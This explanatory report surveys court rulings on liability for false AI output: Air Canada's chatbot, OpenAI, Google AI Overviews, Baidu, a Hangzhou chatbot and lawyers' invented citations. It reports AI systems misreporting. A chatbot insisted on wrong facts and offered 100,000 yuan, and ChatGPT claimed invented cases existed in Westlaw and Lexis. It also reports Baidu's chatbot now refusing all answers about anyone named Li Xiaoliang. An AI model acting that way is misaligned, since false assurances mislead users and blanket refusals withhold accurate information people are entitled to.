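Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied six days after the conversation, but the airline refused. The chatbot's reply had linked to another page on the airline's website, which said that passengers could not request the reduced fare after travelling.

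In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a false statement by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

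The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and no way for them to know which part to trust. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't supply them, so the decision leaves open whether contract terms could have protected it.

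A grounding check against the linked page would have caught this error. The tribunal required Air Canada to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, but did not require such a check. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. Records of grounding checks might have helped the airline, but they might not have changed the result. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

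*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is famous but carries little legal weight. In an email to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today cites the case in advising companies, among other things, to warn consumers about an AI tool's limitations and train the tool to give accurate results. This advice is sensible, but the tribunal did not hold that companies must do either.

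### A chatbot's promise of compensation

In 2025, a user named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university and got inaccurate information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the error only after Liang gave it the admissions information from the university's website. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

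CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at the firm King & Wood Mallesons, uses the court's official summary to explain its reasoning. The promise of compensation didn't bind the company because an AI system can't form a legal intention under Chinese law, and nothing showed that the company had used the chatbot to express the company's own intention. Liang also couldn't reasonably rely on generated text as a commitment by the company.

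Different facts explain the apparent conflict with *Moffatt*. Moffatt relied on an airline's description of its own fares, which customers normally expect to be right, while Liang relied on an offer that no sensible company would make. A bank whose chatbot misstated an overdraft fee would be much closer to Air Canada's position.

The court then chose fault-based liability over strict product liability. Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to show that the company failed to take proper care, whereas strict liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The court reasoned that generative AI is a service without stable, inspectable quality standards, and that strict liability would hold back innovation.

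To decide whether the company was at fault, the court considered three duties:

- The company has to review toxic, harmful and illegal content strictly, but it doesn't have to guarantee that other content is accurate.
- It has to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and add specific warnings when a professional question concerns someone's safety or property.
- It has to use the technical measures that are standard in the industry, with higher requirements in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

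The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface. It also showed that it had completed the required security filings and used several layers of safeguards to make its output more reliable. The court therefore found the company not at fault, and it also found that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

Retrieval may well count among the industry's standard measures, so a deployer in China that doesn't use it could find it harder to show that it took proper care. But the court was lenient partly because, in its view, checking every answer was technically unrealistic for a general chatbot that receives unpredictable questions on every subject. A landlord's assistant gets a narrow range of questions and has the documents to check its answers against, so its owner could not make that argument nearly as well.

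### An accusation that the reader doubted

A false statement can also harm someone who never used the system. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to the summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun rights group, and Walters was the group's chief financial officer. He had never held that post, and the complaint made no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

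In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). The judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Riehl also admitted that he did not believe the output (Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025).

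The court gave other reasons too. Walters was a public figure, so under American law he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that he could not. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of AI defamation disputes, adds that he could not show negligence or any damage, and that it had found no report of an appeal by November 15, 2026.

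Because the ruling rested on so many reasons, nobody can tell whether the warnings alone would have been enough. Warnings would offer less protection to a company whose customers have every reason to believe its assistant. Grounding played no part in the ruling, even though the error was a textbook grounding failure. Software that compared the summary with the complaint would have found no support for the accusation.

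### A search summary about two publishers

The most important ruling for systems that show sources comes from a Munich regional court. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. On May 28, 2026, the court issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop.

The Munich court's decision depended on whether the summary was Google's own statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect participants, liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as directly liable because an AI Overview rearranges the content of other people's pages into a new account instead of just listing them, and in this case it contained assertions that appeared on none of the cited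 pages. The court also found that search engines get special protection because the internet would be unusable without them, which isn't true of summaries.

Google argued that users could check the links. The court rejected this because the overview read as a complete answer and gave no visible sign that it might be unreliable. In response to the ruling, Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Connor reports for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Google had to pay 80% of the legal costs and planned to appeal.

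The publishers did not have to prove lost sales. False factual claims infringe a company's personality rights under German law, and TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that this entitles the company to an injunction. An injunction is easier to get than compensation because it stops the statement from recurring.

The lack of grounding clearly counted against the defendant here. The ruling doesn't settle what would have happened if a web page had accused the publishers of running scams and the overview had repeated this accurately with a link. That answer would have been grounded, but Google would still have composed a new text from other people's pages, so a court could easily reach the same result.

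Vetrugno concludes that the principle extends beyond search and makes every business responsible for whatever its generative AI tells people. That goes further than the court did, but several other German rulings point the same way. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for a false claim that an association received government funding, according to *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Courts in Frankfurt and Hamm have accepted similar liability under competition law. The Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the question is not yet settled.

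### A lawyer with a namesake

A link to a source can make an error worse, as a dispute in Nanjing shows. In September 2024, the lawyer Li Xiaoliang found that Baidu's search engine was suggesting questions about his supposed prison sentence. One search produced an AI answer stating that "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. A photo of Li in his lawyer's robe appeared next to the answer.

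Baidu's AI answer linked to a document titled as a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site NetEase. Baidu said its model had matched Li's photo with search results about someone else with the same name. 新浪网's *【普法宣传】“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), which reprints an account credited to the newspaper of China's courts, instead describes the sentence as invented, with no real judgment behind it. If Baidu is right, a simple grounding check could have passed the claim, because a source did report that a Li Xiaoliang went to prison, although it was a different person.

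Li sued for damage to his reputation and sought more than 450,000 yuan. Baidu argued that it could not have foreseen the error, that the technology was at an early stage, and that the law should treat a technology provider as neutral. Baidu lost, and its appeal failed in 2026. The courts held that Baidu had moved from collecting information to producing content, and that a company that actively processes and publishes information has a higher duty to review it. They ordered only a written apology, because Li had not proved any financial loss and Baidu had already removed the answer. They did not hold Baidu liable for the suggested searches.

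Li told reporters that Baidu apologised only after he asked the court to enforce the judgment. By September 2026, Baidu had applied for a retrial, and its chatbot was answering questions about Li by saying it had found nothing relevant. This prevents another false accusation, but Li objects that it also blocks accurate answers about him and everyone who shares his name.

Some Chinese scholars want companies to do more than apologise. 法治网's *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), from China's Legal Daily, reports their proposal that claims about crimes should come from authoritative databases or have several independent sources. The courts did not order this. A database of judgments alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the system would still have needed to establish which Li Xiaoliang the judgment was about.

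In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued national guidance that makes fault the default basis for liability in AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that judges should consider the risks, the precautions and how well each party could foresee and control the harm. A provider may also be liable if it doesn't act promptly after receiving proper notice that its service is producing content that violates someone's personality rights. A deployer therefore needs a way to receive complaints and correct answers quickly, even answers with high grounding scores.

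### What the outcomes had in common

| Case | Defendant | Legal basis | Warnings or links | Harm shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, 2024 | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | Link to the correct page didn't help | Yes, C$650.88 | Airline paid |
| Walters, 2025 | Provider | Defamation | Warnings helped | No | OpenAI won |
| Liang, 2025 | Provider | Fault-based liability | Warnings helped | No | Provider won |
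| Li, 2026 | Provider | Damage to reputation | Link to a judgment didn't help | Reputation, but no proven financial loss | Written apology |
| Munich publishers, 2026 | Provider | Corporate personality rights | No visible warning, and links didn't help | Not needed for an injunction | Injunction, subject to appeal |

Only Air Canada was sued mainly as a deployer. The companies in the other four cases had built the AI systems themselves, so those rulings don't show how a court would divide responsibility between, say, a bank and the company that supplied its model. But the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the information on its website without asking who had built the chatbot, so a bank has little reason to expect that its supplier would be held responsible instead.

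Warnings helped in the two cases where the defendant won, but for different reasons. In Georgia, they affected whether a reader would believe the accusation. In Hangzhou, giving them was one of the company's duties. Neither ruling makes a warning a complete defence, and a warning that only the user sees does little to help a person like Li, whom the answer defames to others. A deployer that advertises verified answers would also struggle to argue that customers should have known not to believe them.

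Proof of loss mattered most when the claimant wanted money. Moffatt could calculate the difference between two fares, whereas Walters, Liang and Li could not prove a financial loss. Two pending American cases may test claims with more at stake. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) reports the company's claim that customers left after seeing the statement, and 報新聞 reports a claimed loss of $24.7 million in 2024. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether the summary was defamatory. In July, a Delaware judge refused to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's models falsely accused him of sexual assault.

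In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, Cai writes that courts in China, Germany and the United States increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. The rulings from 2026 support this. But Cai's examples include Liang and Walters, who both lost their cases, so the trend is more towards expecting care from providers than making them pay for every error.

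### Retrieved articles as a defence

In a third Chinese case, the defendant tried to rely directly on sources. After a livestreamer died, someone used AI to write a script for a video about the death. The first draft included no reporting, so the user asked the AI to add some. The AI searched several platforms, found articles and revised the script, which the user recorded and posted. The video claimed that the streamer had worked 15 hours a day and that the streamer's team had pressed for more broadcasts against medical advice. The streamer's agency sued.

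The user argued that the script was based on published information. The Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院) rejected this argument, according to its own summary, *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026), because the user had not named the sources or checked their reliability, and couldn't prove that the claims were true. The court ordered an apology and some compensation.

This is the clearest ruling on whether retrieval excuses a false statement, and the court held that it did not in this case. The defendant was an individual user, and a company that had carefully chosen the sources in its knowledge base would have a better case. Still, the court asked whether the claims were true and whether the person who published them had checked them, and search results established neither. Together with the Munich ruling, this decision suggests that missing support can count against a defendant, but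 that having a source is at most evidence of care.

### Lawyers who did not check

Courts are much stricter with lawyers, who answer for every authority they cite. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyer asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that they were and that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, had them. The lawyer did not check either database, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, writes that asking the AI again is not verification.

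Three years later, a lawyer for the insurer State Farm made a less obvious mistake. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, an August 2026 blog post by Brinsa, describes a dispute in Los Angeles over a fire-damaged home, in which State Farm's lawyers cited seven nonexistent cases across eight filings. One of the lawyers, Jacquelene Robinson, had used Irys, an AI platform for legal work. She explained that she had wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally. The lead lawyer apologised to the court and the homeowner.

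Irys offers a citation check as a separate function, but Brinsa notes that its current documentation doesn't establish which features Robinson had. A check that every case existed would have missed some of the errors, because the filings also gave real cases the wrong names and attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them. Lawyers need to know which checks a tool has run, so the tool could show beside each citation whether it has confirmed that the case exists, compared the quotation with the text, or established that the decision is still good law.

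English courts have had similar problems. In *Cork v Smith*, a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons used AI to research insolvency law, and it invented the text of a rule. The firm relied on the invented text in two letters to the court, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026). Anyone who opened the official rules could have found the error. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about another case, in which a senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent that apparently came from an AI answer during an internet search. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

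*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected British cases by September. Most such errors in 2026 came from people representing themselves, according to the Guardian. These litigants are less likely to have a legal database to check citations against. China's new judicial guidance requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a court filing, including people representing themselves, to disclose it, verify that the cited laws and cases are real and accurate, and take responsibility for the result.
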